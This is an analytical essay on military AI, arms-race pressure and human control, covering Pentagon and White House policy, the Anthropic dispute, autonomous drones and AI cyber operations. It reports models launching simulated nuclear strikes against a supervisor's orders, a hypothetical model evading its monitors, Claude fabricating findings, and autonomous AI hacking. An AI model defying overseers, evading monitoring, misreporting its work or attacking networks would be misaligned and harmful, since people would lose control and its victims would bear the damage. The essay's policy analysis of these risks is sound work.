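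The instability that Jensen and colleagues found is easier to apply to real decisions. Suppose a model recommends a nuclear threat in one run out of five. An officer who asks once has a 20 percent chance of getting that answer, with nothing to show that it is unusual. Asking five times would probably reveal that the advice varies. Repeating a question is a simple safeguard, but it takes time, and people in a hurry are likely to skip it.

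The experiments also provide little evidence about power-seeking. A model that escalates while playing a national leader may be doing what the game requires, even if it judges the consequences badly. Disobedience would be more relevant to losing control. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment on 12 models in which some launched simulated nuclear strikes against a supervisor's commands, and better reasoning did not remove the risk. This is the most worrying of the simulated results, but it doesn't show whether a model would defy an order outside a game or have the access needed to do harm.

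### Formal authority and real control

AI Frontiers argues that governments will not let machines decide on a nuclear launch. Political leaders are usually confident in their own judgment, and a democratic leader who proposed giving up this decision would probably lose office. Authoritarian rulers are even less inclined to share power. An AI system would have no record of nuclear wars to learn from, and an enemy might manipulate its inputs. Armed forces also have little need for AI here, because nuclear weapons mostly have large targets chosen in advance. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military found none about nuclear decisions.

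This is a strong argument about the launch order. Perimeter supports it too, since even a government that feared losing its whole leadership in minutes kept people in the last step. The argument is a serious objection to the view that loss of control will begin with a computer that holds the launch codes.

AI Frontiers is less convincing about advice. It says that leaders would not blindly follow a machine against their own judgment, but software can influence leaders while they are still forming that judgment. As RAND points out, an AI system with no connection to the launchers could still advise people on escalation. It might rank the warnings, estimate the enemy's losses and draft the options. If a president had three options and all of them involved an attack, the president would have very little real choice, even with full formal authority over the decision.

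AI Frontiers itself describes how this could happen. Leaders under time pressure tend to settle on the first ideas that come up. Many of the most dangerous proposals in the Cuban Missile Crisis came in the early days, before longer discussion ruled them out. If software drafts the first options and leaders have eight minutes instead of several days, they may consider no others.

The argument about launch orders also doesn't cover the conventional decisions that could lead to a nuclear crisis. There are more of these decisions and each seems less important, so commanders have more reason to delegate them to automated systems. A president could keep sole control of nuclear weapons and still have to decide whether to use them after automated systems had started a clash.

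A commander who approves every recommendation has in effect delegated the decisions, but has not yet lost control, because they can still switch the system off. Speed makes losing control more likely because people may notice a problem only after the damage is done. They may also leave the system running when they know something is wrong, because they would be defenceless without it.

An armed force could test how much control its people have by planting known errors among the software's recommendations. If reviewers approve 60 out of 100 planted errors, their approval is a weak safeguard, even if the rules require human judgment. The force could also switch the software off during an exercise to see whether staff can still do the work. If they can't, a commander will find it very hard to order a shutdown in a war.

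## Checking the argument against military deployments

A case fully supports the argument only if a government changed a rule or a deployment, the record shows that a rival's progress was the reason, and the change weakened safeguards such as testing, human approval or the means to switch a system off. Officials often describe military AI as a race, but that description alone does not show that rivalry has made any weapon less safe.

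Even if safeguards held up, a case in which a government hurried because of a rival supports the claim that acting early looks better than waiting. A case that has nothing to do with a rival is weaker evidence, since governments also cut back on testing to save money, to please suppliers or because an enemy is already attacking them.

Most of the usable evidence concerns the United States, which publishes many of its rules and whose Congress, courts and reporters examine them. Outsiders know Chinese and Russian practice largely from what American officials say about it. A longer list of American cases therefore doesn't show that the United States is the most reckless.

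### The rule on autonomous weapons

The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09. Ashton Carter, then deputy defense secretary, issued it in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The current public text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators use "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not specify what level is appropriate.

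Weapons must go through realistic tests against an enemy who adapts. If they can't complete an attack within the time and area their commander intended, they must stop or ask an operator for further input. Operators also need clear procedures for switching functions off.

Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the armed forces field them. If the algorithms, targets or operating environment later change so much that a weapon falls outside what the officials approved, it needs both approvals again.

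The directive's exemptions already allow some delegation for speed. Weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against missiles and other objects can skip the senior review if an operator supervises them and the attack is too fast or too large to handle otherwise. The directive also does not cover cyber capabilities or any system that is not a weapon, so it may not apply to software that only ranks targets for a commander. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that this software should itself count as a weapon system, because it may select the targets and decide when to strike them.

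The 2023 revision is a poor example of rivalry weakening a safeguard. Michael Horowitz, who then directed the Pentagon's policy on emerging capabilities, told reporters that the department must reissue, update or cancel its directives every ten years and that this timetable drove the release. He described the changes as relatively minor, according to Breaking Defense. The Arms Control Association, by contrast, thought the new text was meant to speed up deployment by clarifying the review process. But clarifying a review does not necessarily weaken it, and neither account attributes the revision to a competitor's weapons.

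Horowitz also said that the directive does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon. The United States could therefore field a fully autonomous lethal weapon without changing the directive, if the senior officials approved the weapon.

### "Speed wins"

The Pentagon, now also called the Department of War (2026), adopted an AI strategy on 9 January 2026 and cited rivalry as the reason. In a memorandum to senior leaders, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called military AI a race and wrote that "speed wins". He told officials to treat risk trade-offs as if the country were at war.

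Several of Hegseth's orders affect safeguards. He wanted the newest commercial models in service within 30 days of their public release and made this a primary criterion for choosing suppliers. He set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive requirements not set by statute, and his list of obstacles to remove included policies on testing, evaluation and certification. He also gave officials 180 days to add "any lawful use" language to contracts for AI services, because he wanted models free of supplier policies that might limit lawful military uses.

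The 30-day target could leave little time to find faults. Suppose that installing a model and checking its security take ten days, leaving 20 for testing, and that a fault shows up on average once in 60 days of testing. Testers would have a 28 percent chance of finding it in time, compared with 86 percent if they had 120 days to test. The supplier's own tests before release would improve those odds, and a missed fault matters less in software that drafts emails than in software that recommends targets. But Hegseth wanted the latest models at all levels of the force, and one of his priority projects would build AI agents for everything from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes.

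The Barrier Removal Board's power appears to extend to the senior review in Directive 3000.09, since the review is department policy rather than law. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the board has ever used its power on that review. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) notes that the Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies the directive or to which weapons.

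Safety researchers have worried most about Hegseth's statement in the memorandum that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." He does not define alignment. In AI research the word usually means that a system pursues the aims its developers intended, and on that reading Hegseth accepted some risk of losing control in exchange for speed. But officials also use it for agreement among offices and policies. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) quotes a speech from the same month in which Hegseth made almost the same remark just after complaining about slow staffing and committee cycles. That context favours the bureaucratic meaning but isn't conclusive, and on either meaning he was telling officials to tolerate less checking.

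The memorandum therefore documents a policy change and a rivalry that motivated it. It also authorises officials to weaken safeguards, but the safeguards became weaker only if officials used that authority.

### Did testing and oversight get weaker?

The best public evidence comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. For a report published on 14 October 2026, it surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including tools that identify targets. KJZZ reports that four of the ten said their project's requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's 2021 tenets for responsible AI. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. The Pentagon's Responsible AI Division had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February and was unlikely to fill the rest.

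These are real weaknesses, especially the uncertainty about monitoring, since operators cannot correct faults they don't notice. But most of the teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets, and some projects were at an early stage. The sample is also so small that, even if the GAO had picked the projects at random, four out of ten would be compatible with a true share anywhere between about 12 and 74 percent. Without earlier figures, the survey cannot show that anything got worse after January. The Pentagon had authorised those ten posts in 2023, so some of the neglect may predate Hegseth's memorandum.

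Some newer rules are strict. In instructions that took effect on 8 September 2026, the Pentagon's chief information officer told software teams to treat AI-generated code as unverified. A person must review and approve any AI-generated change to functions that affect safety or security, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Hegseth's demand for speed evidently did not stop other officials from adding checks.

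Safeguards have become faster for weapons that shoot down or jam drones. A Pentagon memorandum, described in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, directs lawyers to finish most reviews of such weapons within ten days of receiving the necessary information. The armed services may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates a new risk. Approving officials must treat delay as an operational risk and give written reasons for any refusal. Hegseth issued a corrected copy of the memorandum on 10 November (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

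Skipping a duplicate review may not reduce safety. The demand for written reasons is more worrying because it makes refusal more work than approval, which may sway a tired reviewer. But the memorandum's stated purpose is to protect American bases and airspace from drones, not to get ahead of another country's AI programme. It also covers counter-drone systems in general, many of which need little or no AI. It shows how urgency can affect a review, but it is weak evidence about an AI race.

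### Autonomy in the targeting doctrine

The Pentagon revised its doctrine for choosing targets in April 2026 without announcing the change. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes a new chapter about a future in which AI systems start actions and people monitor them. According to the doctrine, people currently start the actions. The doctrine cites the speed of future warfare and adversaries' advances in AI as reasons the United States "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems."

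Here a military document gives rivalry as a reason for removing people from decisions, which is close to what the argument predicts. But the passage is about what might become necessary. The doctrine also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for ethical guidelines, though it provides none. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously and that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. The statement leaves out how much time that person has and what they can check.

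### What NSPM-11 changed

President Trump signed the memorandum NSPM-11, *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise*, on 5 June 2026. It applies to the intelligence agencies as well as the Pentagon. Trump accused earlier administrations of slowing adoption with bureaucracy while competitors deployed autonomous technologies "with little regard for appropriate human oversight", and ordered agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment.

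NSPM-11 also requires agencies to assure that their AI is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and to take corrective action, which is nearly the opposite of loss of control. On paper, then, the memorandum forbids the outcome the argument predicts. It also calls for rigorous testing before and during use, research on control, and standard test methods, which officials had 120 days to submit for review.

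The memorandum also requires agencies to ensure that no company can, without the government's knowledge and approval, disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system that the armed forces depend on. Officials must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, although agency heads may grant exceptions for up to a year.

Without the limit in NSPM-11, a supplier, or a hacker who had broken into it, could influence the outcome of a battle by switching off a model. But the limit also removes a possible safeguard. If a company discovers that a model in military use has learned to evade its monitors, it has to warn the government and wait for approval, whereas with a switch it could stop the model at once. The delay matters little if officials act quickly, but commanders who feel defenceless without the system may want to keep it running. Under NSPM-11,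 stopping a dangerous system therefore depends more on the government's own ability and willingness to do so.

Experts disagree about how sharply NSPM-11 departs from earlier policy. DefenseScoop describes it as reversing multiple oversight requirements from the Biden administration. *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* is more favourable. In it, Horowitz, who worked on these policies at the Pentagon under President Biden, finds "more continuity than change" once the rhetoric is set aside. In particular, both presidents hold human commanders responsible for how they use AI. His co-author Vinh Nguyen, the first chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency (NSA), thinks the administration requires speed and safeguards together.

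Horowitz's view of the memorandum that replaced Biden's is useful because he has little reason to flatter it. But he also doubts whether people will trust this White House to carry it out. Nguyen describes a change that could improve or weaken safety. Biden's framework sent advanced models to a civilian standards body for voluntary tests, whereas NSPM-11 moves testing inside the national security agencies and makes assurance a condition of contracts. The new tests are harder for companies to refuse, but fewer outsiders may see the results.

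NSPM-11 therefore meets the test only in part. It changed the rules and mentions competitors, but it adds some safeguards while removing others.

### The missing revision of Directive 3000.09

NSPM-11 also gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to update Directive 3000.09, and ordered a review every year after that. By 10 November, no revised directive had been published, though the Pentagon may have finished one without releasing it. The 2023 text is therefore still the latest public version, and nobody outside the government can say what a new one would change.

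In a letter sent before the deadline, Senator Gallego (2026) asked how the new directive would prevent autonomous weapons from killing American troops by mistake. He doubted that 90 days allowed enough analysis, and warned that an adversary might cause an accident by manipulating "hastily fielded systems". An ally could then restrict American access to its bases or airspace. Even a government focused on its rivals should care about this risk of haste, because such an accident would help those rivals.

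The missed deadline is weak evidence in either direction, because officials may be taking care, they may disagree, or the Pentagon may just be slow. If a revision appears, the most revealing parts will be the senior review, the exemptions for defensive weapons and the rule on modified algorithms. Under that rule, a weapon built around an AI model might need senior approval again each time the model is replaced, which would make it hard to follow a policy of replacing models within 30 days of a new release.

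### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company sought assurances that the military would not use its Claude models in fully autonomous weapons or for domestic mass surveillance. After Hegseth's January memorandum, the Pentagon insisted on access for all lawful purposes, and Anthropic refused to drop the two limits.

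On 27 February 2026 Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. Hegseth then directed the Pentagon to designate the company a supply-chain risk and to bar defence contractors from working with it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). He made the formal determination on 3 March under two laws, and Anthropic challenged it in two courts. However, the NSA was still using the company's Claude Mythos model in June, according to Modern Diplomacy's *What Happens When the US Military Puts AI in Charge* (2026).

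Anthropic won the first case on 27 August, when a federal judge in California struck down the designation made under one of the laws, which concerns the risk that an adversary will compromise a system. The judge also found that the government had unconstitutionally punished Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

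Anthropic lost the second case on 25 September, when the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law. That law covers the risk that "any person" might sabotage or manipulate a system, and the majority held that the person need not be hostile. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the court thought Claude's training could constrain military operations even if Anthropic had no access to the model after delivery. The dissenting judge would have required malicious intent. Anthropic has challenged the ruling, and the matter was still unresolved on 13 November, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

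The Pentagon changed its terms, and a safeguard was lost where other suppliers accepted them. A limit in a private contract may be a poor substitute for law, but Anthropic's would have ruled out fully autonomous weapons, which Directive 3000.09 allows after review.

The link to rivalry is weaker. Hegseth presented his whole strategy as a race, but he justified the "any lawful use" clause by the need for models without suppliers' restrictions. In court, the government based its case on reliability. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports the government's evidence that Claude would not answer some questions from researchers at one agency, and that Anthropic had objected that a possible military operation would break its terms of use. The Pentagon feared that people might die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation,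 and a government with no rival in AI could have the same fear.

Both sides could describe their position as a defence of human control. A commander could say that a model that refuses a lawful order is out of control, because it acts against the intentions of the person responsible for it. Anthropic could say that its limits keep people in charge of decisions to kill. Training a model to refuse unlawful orders may also make it refuse similar lawful ones. Removing the refusals would leave only the law and the chain of command to stop an unlawful order.

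### China's drones and the American response

The clearest case of a government hurrying because of a rival is the American response to a Chinese parade. In September 2025 China displayed drones in Beijing that could fly autonomously into battle beside fighter jets. Three American officials told the New York Times that the Pentagon concluded its own programme was behind (*Mutually automated destruction*, carried by The Indian Express). American officials then pressed defence companies to move faster. In March 2026 Anduril began making similar drones in Ohio, three months ahead of schedule. One defence official described this as part of an effort to close the gap with China.

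The sequence looks like a security dilemma, in which one side's display of strength led the other to build faster. Both the change and the motive are on record, though the motive comes from unnamed officials. But the report gives no sign that Anduril or the Pentagon skipped a test to gain the three months. A factory can open early because the builders finished early. Producing a drone sooner also doesn't mean giving it more authority to fire.

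Hegseth went further on 30 September 2026 and announced a four-star command for autonomous warfare because, he said, the Pentagon's system for buying weapons could not keep up with technology (Oliverio, 2026, *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*). The command is still a plan. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* describes a small office that is to plan the path to it by October 2027 and try out a buying process based on rapid testing and fielding. Rapid testing might mean fewer tests, or it might let soldiers find faults in field trials before the Pentagon buys thousands of drones.

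### Practice in other countries

American officials say that China is developing systems that would let dozens of drones coordinate attacks without human input, and that both China and Russia are experimenting with AI that makes battlefield decisions on its own. These claims come from a rival with an interest in making the threat look large, and they concern development more than use. A spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington called for a "prudent and responsible attitude" to military AI, but that statement is no better evidence of what Chinese engineers are doing.

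Russia has achieved less with military autonomy than it planned. In 2014 its planners aimed to make 30 percent of the country's combat power autonomous by 2025. An unmanned armed vehicle that the Russian army tried out in Syria in 2018 lost its signal and missed its targets. Russia has made more progress with the Lancet, an attack drone. Human pilots guided the early version, and Russia has since added features that let the drone pick out targets itself.

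Ukraine turned to cheap drones because Russia had more soldiers, weapons and money. Its forces adapted hobbyists' racing drones, and some later gained autonomous functions. Rivalry plays a part, since each side has changed its weapons in response to the other, but the pressure comes from a war already under way. An army that is losing people every day has good reason to accept an unreliable drone, whatever it believes about who will lead in AI in ten years. The war therefore shows how quickly armed forces can lower their standards under fire, but not that fear of a future rival has the same effect in peacetime.

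The best-known account of Israeli decision support in Gaza comes from the magazine +972. Citing unnamed intelligence officers, it reported in 2024 that a system called Lavender had marked tens of thousands of Palestinians as suspected militants, and that officers often spent about 20 seconds on each before approving a strike. The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants and said its analysts check targets independently. If the officers were right, human review had become cursory. But Hamas was not competing with Israel to build such systems, so demand for more targets is a likelier motive than rivalry in AI. People evidently can hand over decisions to AI without such rivalry.

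### Reasons to doubt that there is an arms race

Some experts think "race" is the wrong word for what armed forces are doing with AI. Horowitz compares AI to electricity, which also transformed armies without anybody speaking of an electricity arms race. Paul Scharre, who has written widely on autonomous weapons, argued in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that AI takes up too small a share of military spending to count as an arms race. Spending has grown since then, but the Pentagon's latest request for autonomous systems, which the Indian Express puts at more than $13 billion, would still be little more than 1 percent of a defence budget of about a trillion dollars.

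Scharre's point is a good reason not to compare military AI with the naval race before 1914, when battleships dominated budgets, but it is less relevant to safety. Waiving a test costs nothing and may save money, so a government could take large risks while spending only a small share of its budget on military AI. Scharre himself warned that the perception of a race could lead states to cut corners on testing.

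A more practical objection is that armed forces are bad at adopting AI, however much their leaders want it. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, examines eight bottlenecks to adoption, using autonomous drones as a case study. Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, interviewed people in the Pentagon, the Ukrainian armed forces, industry and universities. He found that American military AI still consists mostly of narrow tools that help people process data for intelligence, targeting and logistics. Such tools greatly increased the speed and scale of American airstrikes in Iran, but drones still need a lot of attention from their pilots.

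In peacetime or a limited war, Steckler expects adoption to remain slow because of military culture, cumbersome politics and bureaucracy, and a weakened industrial base. American manufacturers also lack alternatives to the Chinese components they would need to make autonomous drones in large numbers. These obstacles count against the idea that an order to hurry leads directly to dangerous deployments. Hegseth can demand the latest models within 30 days, but training soldiers, developing new doctrine and building factories will take longer.

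However, some of the bottlenecks do not protect against a loss of control. A shortage of motors limits the number of drones but does not make them more reliable. Software also faces fewer industrial obstacles, so decision-support systems may spread long before drone swarms do. Steckler himself wants testing, evaluation and oversight to be "modernized, not eliminated", and warns that gutting them would endanger soldiers and could make conflict more likely.

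Steckler expects a total war with a country such as China to remove most of the bottlenecks, partly because leaders would shorten reviews and every level of the armed forces would want whatever seemed to work. Technical and industrial problems would take longer to solve. If he is right, officials could waive a safety review on the first day of such a war, possibly months before engineers could make the weapon reliable.

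## Checking the argument against cyber operations

The parts shortages that hold back autonomous drones barely affect cyber operations, where the weapon is software. Attackers also have a reason to prepare early, because they usually have to enter a network long before they want to disrupt it.

### Access that spoils

Breaking into a well-defended network takes time. Intruders may steal a password or exploit a software flaw, then spend weeks moving quietly toward the machines they want to reach. A government that starts this work when a crisis breaks out will probably finish too late. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *How AI Is Transforming China’s Nation-State Hacking Operations*, many experts believe that China is already "pre-positioning" itself in rivals' critical networks so that it could disrupt services in a war.

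Access gained this way can disappear without warning. The most valuable flaws are zero-days, which the software's maker does not yet know about. Attackers can no longer use them once the maker issues a patch and the target installs it. If the chance of this is 5 percent a month, a flaw has a 54 percent chance of remaining usable for a year (0.95^12). At 20 percent a month, the chance is 7 percent. Many attacks also need several flaws in sequence. If an attack needs three, and each is patched independently of the others, the chance that all three remain usable for a year is 16 percent at the lower rate and about 1 in 3,000 at the higher one.

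Using a flaw can reveal it, so a government has to choose between using it now and saving it for a war. Suppose a flaw is worth 10 if used today to steal documents and 100 if used in a war, and the government thinks there is a 30 percent chance of war a year from now. Saving the flaw is worth about 16 at the lower rate, so the government waits, but only 2 at the higher rate, so it uses the flaw now.

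In this example, faster patching leads to more spying, which falls far short of war. Small Wars Journal (2026) similarly predicts that using AI to find flaws at scale will lead to constant low-level conflict over the networks and logistics that American forces depend on, rather than a decisive cyber strike.

A crisis gives a government more reason to use its cyber weapons early, because defenders who expect an attack search harder for intruders, change passwords and disconnect machines. If they would find half of the government's access to their systems in the first week, a government that waited a week would go to war with half its cyber weapons. *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (Healey and Jervis, 2020) argues that cyber capabilities tempt states to use them early in a major crisis, when war may seem likely anyway and surprise is valuable. If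 both sides felt this temptation, each would have a reason to strike before the other did.

CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes a July 2026 exercise on how China might use such access in a crisis over Taiwan. Members of two House committees defended American infrastructure against an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented operations. The agent first disrupted West Coast ports for three to five days, then targeted the logistics software and data that the American team had left exposed. It aimed more to delay American forces than to do permanent damage.

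The results depend on the rules, under which each side spread a limited number of tokens over ten targets. The exercise is also weak evidence about escalation, which CSIS lists among the topics for later games.

### Faster discovery helps both sides

AI that finds flaws quickly shortens the life of every flaw, because defenders can use it too. A state might find two useful flaws each month and lose 5 percent of its stock to patches. Its stock will settle at 40, where it loses as many as it finds. If AI lets it find eight a month but also lets defenders remove 20 percent, the stock will still settle at 40. Each flaw now lasts five months on average instead of 20, so the state has more reason to use each one quickly. But it has no more reason to start a war this month than next, when its stock will be just as large.

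A state has a stronger incentive to attack preventively if its rival's defences improve first. If the state still finds only two flaws a month while its rival begins removing 20 percent of the state's stock each month, that stock falls to about 25 after three months and continues to shrink toward 10.

Patches can help attackers, because comparing a program before and after the fix shows what was wrong with it. Google's researchers found a system they call exploit_agent that does this automatically, then writes an attack and launches it before companies can install the patch, according to Free Press Journal's *Google Says 'Era Of Autonomous Attacks Has Arrived' As Hackers Use AI*. Suppose 1,000 companies use a program, and each week a fifth of those still exposed install the patch. An attacker who needs four weeks to prepare will find about 410 companies exposed, while one who needs a day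 will find nearly all of them exposed.

Defenders can automate their repairs too, but officials warn that rushed fixes may cause outages, according to Hindustan Times' *China-linked hackers likely breached US agencies like FBI and CIA, using AI*. Goldstein writes in *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI* that it is unclear whether defenders will protect their systems in time.

The attackers' tools are improving. In 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos became the first model to complete the UK AI Security Institute's 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network. Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Engineers Deploy Inside NSA to Run Mythos Cyber AI* also reports this result. SlashGear's *Google Issues Ominous Warning* reports that attackers exploited more than 20 zero-days in August 2026, compared with an average of eight a month a year earlier. Some of that increase may come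 from defenders noticing more attacks.

### How far "defend forward" is preemption

In 2018, the United States adopted a policy of early action in cyberspace. The Defense Department said it would "defend forward", which means disrupting hostile cyber activity at its source, before it reaches American networks. US Cyber Command's related concept, persistent engagement, calls for constant contact with adversaries instead of waiting for an attack. The command's teams may operate in an adversary's networks, or search an ally's networks at the ally's invitation.

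Fischerkeller and Harknett, two scholars who helped develop the idea, argue that earlier thinking focused too much on attacks that might destroy things or kill people. They think the continuous competition below the level of armed conflict may matter more.

Much of what the policy covers is a response to hostile campaigns already under way, so it is neither preemption nor prevention. Watching a rival's hackers to warn their targets is intelligence work. Disabling a server about to be used in an attack is preemption, while damaging a hacking unit because it will have better tools next year is prevention.

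Real operations can be harder to classify. The Washington Post reported in 2019 that on the day of the 2018 midterm elections, Cyber Command cut off internet access for the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that ran fake social media accounts. The operation resembled preemption because officials feared interference that day, but the company had already been interfering for years.

The policy still rewards moving early, because disrupting an attack at its source requires gaining access in advance. This creates a security dilemma, since a rival that discovers the intruder may not be able to tell whether it came to watch hackers or to shut down a power station. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020) examines this problem between the United States and China and concludes that the risk of inadvertent escalation in a future crisis "cannot be dismissed".

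Critics also doubt that the offensive approach works. In a Cato Institute analysis of cyber operations from 2000 to 2016, attacks neither provoked nor deterred further attacks. This finding weakens the case for defending forward, but also the objection that it will set off a spiral of retaliation.

American policy has nevertheless continued to favour offence. The national cyber strategy of March 2026 calls for offensive and defensive operations to disrupt hostile networks, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth Issues Memo to Counter Foreign Threats to Elections*. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Pentagon cyber strategy expected as soon as next week, sources say* that in September officials previewed a Pentagon strategy that stresses offensive operations and AI.

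### The NSA and Claude Mythos

Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April 2026 because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. That month, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) revealed that the NSA was using the model even though the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic. By June the NSA was reportedly using it for hacking, according to Semafor's *US National Security Agency reportedly using Mythos for hacking*. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* said that Anthropic engineers were working at the agency, but that it was unclear whether they took part in active operations.

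In August, officials told the New York Times that the NSA was testing Mythos on American military networks and using it to look for weaknesses in networks belonging to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran, according to Hindustan Times' *US AI arms race*. Vanguardia's *EU busca el dominio de la IA militar* adds that critical tests were under way to see whether the model could hack highly protected foreign networks. A senior official who had recently left the government said giving up Mythos would have amounted to "unilateral disarmament".

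The remark is good evidence that at least some officials believe AI brings a large advantage that a rival would exploit. But it describes only part of what the NSA would have lost. NSA officials argued that finding and fixing flaws in the Pentagon's own systems would be much harder without Mythos, and a government with no wish to attack anyone would have the same reason to keep the model. The blacklist also came from a dispute over the terms of use, so letting the NSA keep using Mythos did not mean skipping a test or removing a human check.

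The government was stricter with a later model, Mythos 5, which reportedly entered almost all of the NSA's systems within hours during a controlled test. The Commerce Department then barred foreign nationals from using it, including citizens of close American allies, according to Defence Industry Europe's *U.S. limits access to advanced Anthropic AI models*. Parts of the NSA also lost access (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*). Officials who saw every restriction as disarmament would hardly have accepted these limits. However, limits on who may use a model do not determine how much it may do unsupervised.

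### How much other operators delegate

The espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 was an early case of large-scale delegation to AI. Anthropic attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers built a hacking agent from Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, and the agent carried out 80 to 90 percent of the offensive work with little human direction, according to IAPS's *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks*. Anthropic also said that Claude sometimes overstated its findings or made them up. False results waste an attacker's time and could mislead a government about what its operation achieved.

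Later campaigns needed less expertise. An Anthropic threat report from September 2026 describes Chinese operators, two of them undergraduates, who used several AI agents at once to spy on about 50 organisations and stole data. This account comes from Amuse on X's *Anthropic's 154-Page Warning Is the Best Argument Yet for Beating China*, a newsletter that uses the report to argue for racing China.

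Russia-linked hackers have used agents to rebuild malicious software until security systems no longer detected it. But the security company TrendAI found no evidence that Russian campaigns ran entirely without human supervision, according to LBC's *Fake faces, stolen secrets and online lies*.

Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed an autonomous AI attack on 13 August 2026, according to Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster*. In November, Google reported what it called the first fully automated attack, which involved exploit_agent. Google said the operators were Russian-speaking hackers, which does not mean they worked for the Russian state. The two organisations disagree about which attack came first, but both describe a move from AI that helps a hacker to AI that carries out the attack. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*,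 adds that such tools give up stealth for speed and leave obvious traces. A government that wants to stay hidden in a network until a crisis therefore has a selfish reason to keep people in charge of its most valuable operations.

In December 2026, American officials said that hackers linked to China were suspected of breaching several government agencies with an AI tool called Artex, according to AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026). The targets included the FBI's National Crime Information Center and an intelligence platform used by the CIA. Investigators had not established whether the hackers obtained anything sensitive. Microsoft had warned in November that Artex could go from first scanning a network to gaining lasting, privileged access "in a matter of minutes", according to India TV News' *CIA, FBI systems allegedly breached by China-linked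 hackers using AI tool*.

TechRadar's *Hackers breach CIA system in possible ARTEX cyberattack and leak unclassified data* lists the use of Artex among the early signs pointing to China. That alone is weak evidence, because Microsoft found both criminals and state-sponsored hackers using the tool. According to TechRadar, Artex's developer stopped releasing the code after reports of misuse, but archived and rebranded copies still circulate. Nobody can switch off every copy, even though each one may be doing exactly what its user wants.

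The US Army's cyber command is also developing AI agents to run, defend and attack networks, and plans to give them more autonomy as they prove reliable. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank said in October that a person checks all their work for now (MeriTalk, *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks*, 2026). The Army's principal cyber adviser, Brandon Pugh, said that fear should not keep the Army from embracing AI when "bad actors" might use it anyway. The argument predicts this reasoning, and the Army is expanding what machines do, but it has so far kept the human check.

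### Why hacking has rarely led to war

The historical record is more reassuring than this competition might suggest. According to a paper from the Institute for Defense Analyses, Brandon Valeriano and colleagues examined cyber incidents between rival states from 2000 to 2014 and found no correlation with escalation to crisis or war. Few attacks in the Cato data sought a dramatic, decisive effect. Russia Matters' *The Cyber-Escalation Fallacy* quotes an argument that decades of cyber rivalry have passed without escalation and that the war in Ukraine has reinforced this record.

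An article in War on the Rocks gives several reasons. States fear retaliation for operations that turn deadly, and they learn one another's limits over time. Cyber operations can also give leaders an alternative to force when they feel pressure to act in a crisis. *Frankly, the United States is under attack* (The Monkey Cage, 2018) describes war games in which military officers and students played out an escalating dispute in the South China Sea. The players often tried to calm the crisis and rarely used offensive cyber operations.

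President Trump's reaction to the Artex breaches fits this pattern. "We spy on China, they spy on us," he said. AI had made the intrusions faster, but he still treated them as spying. He might have reacted differently if the hackers had stopped trains or cut off power.

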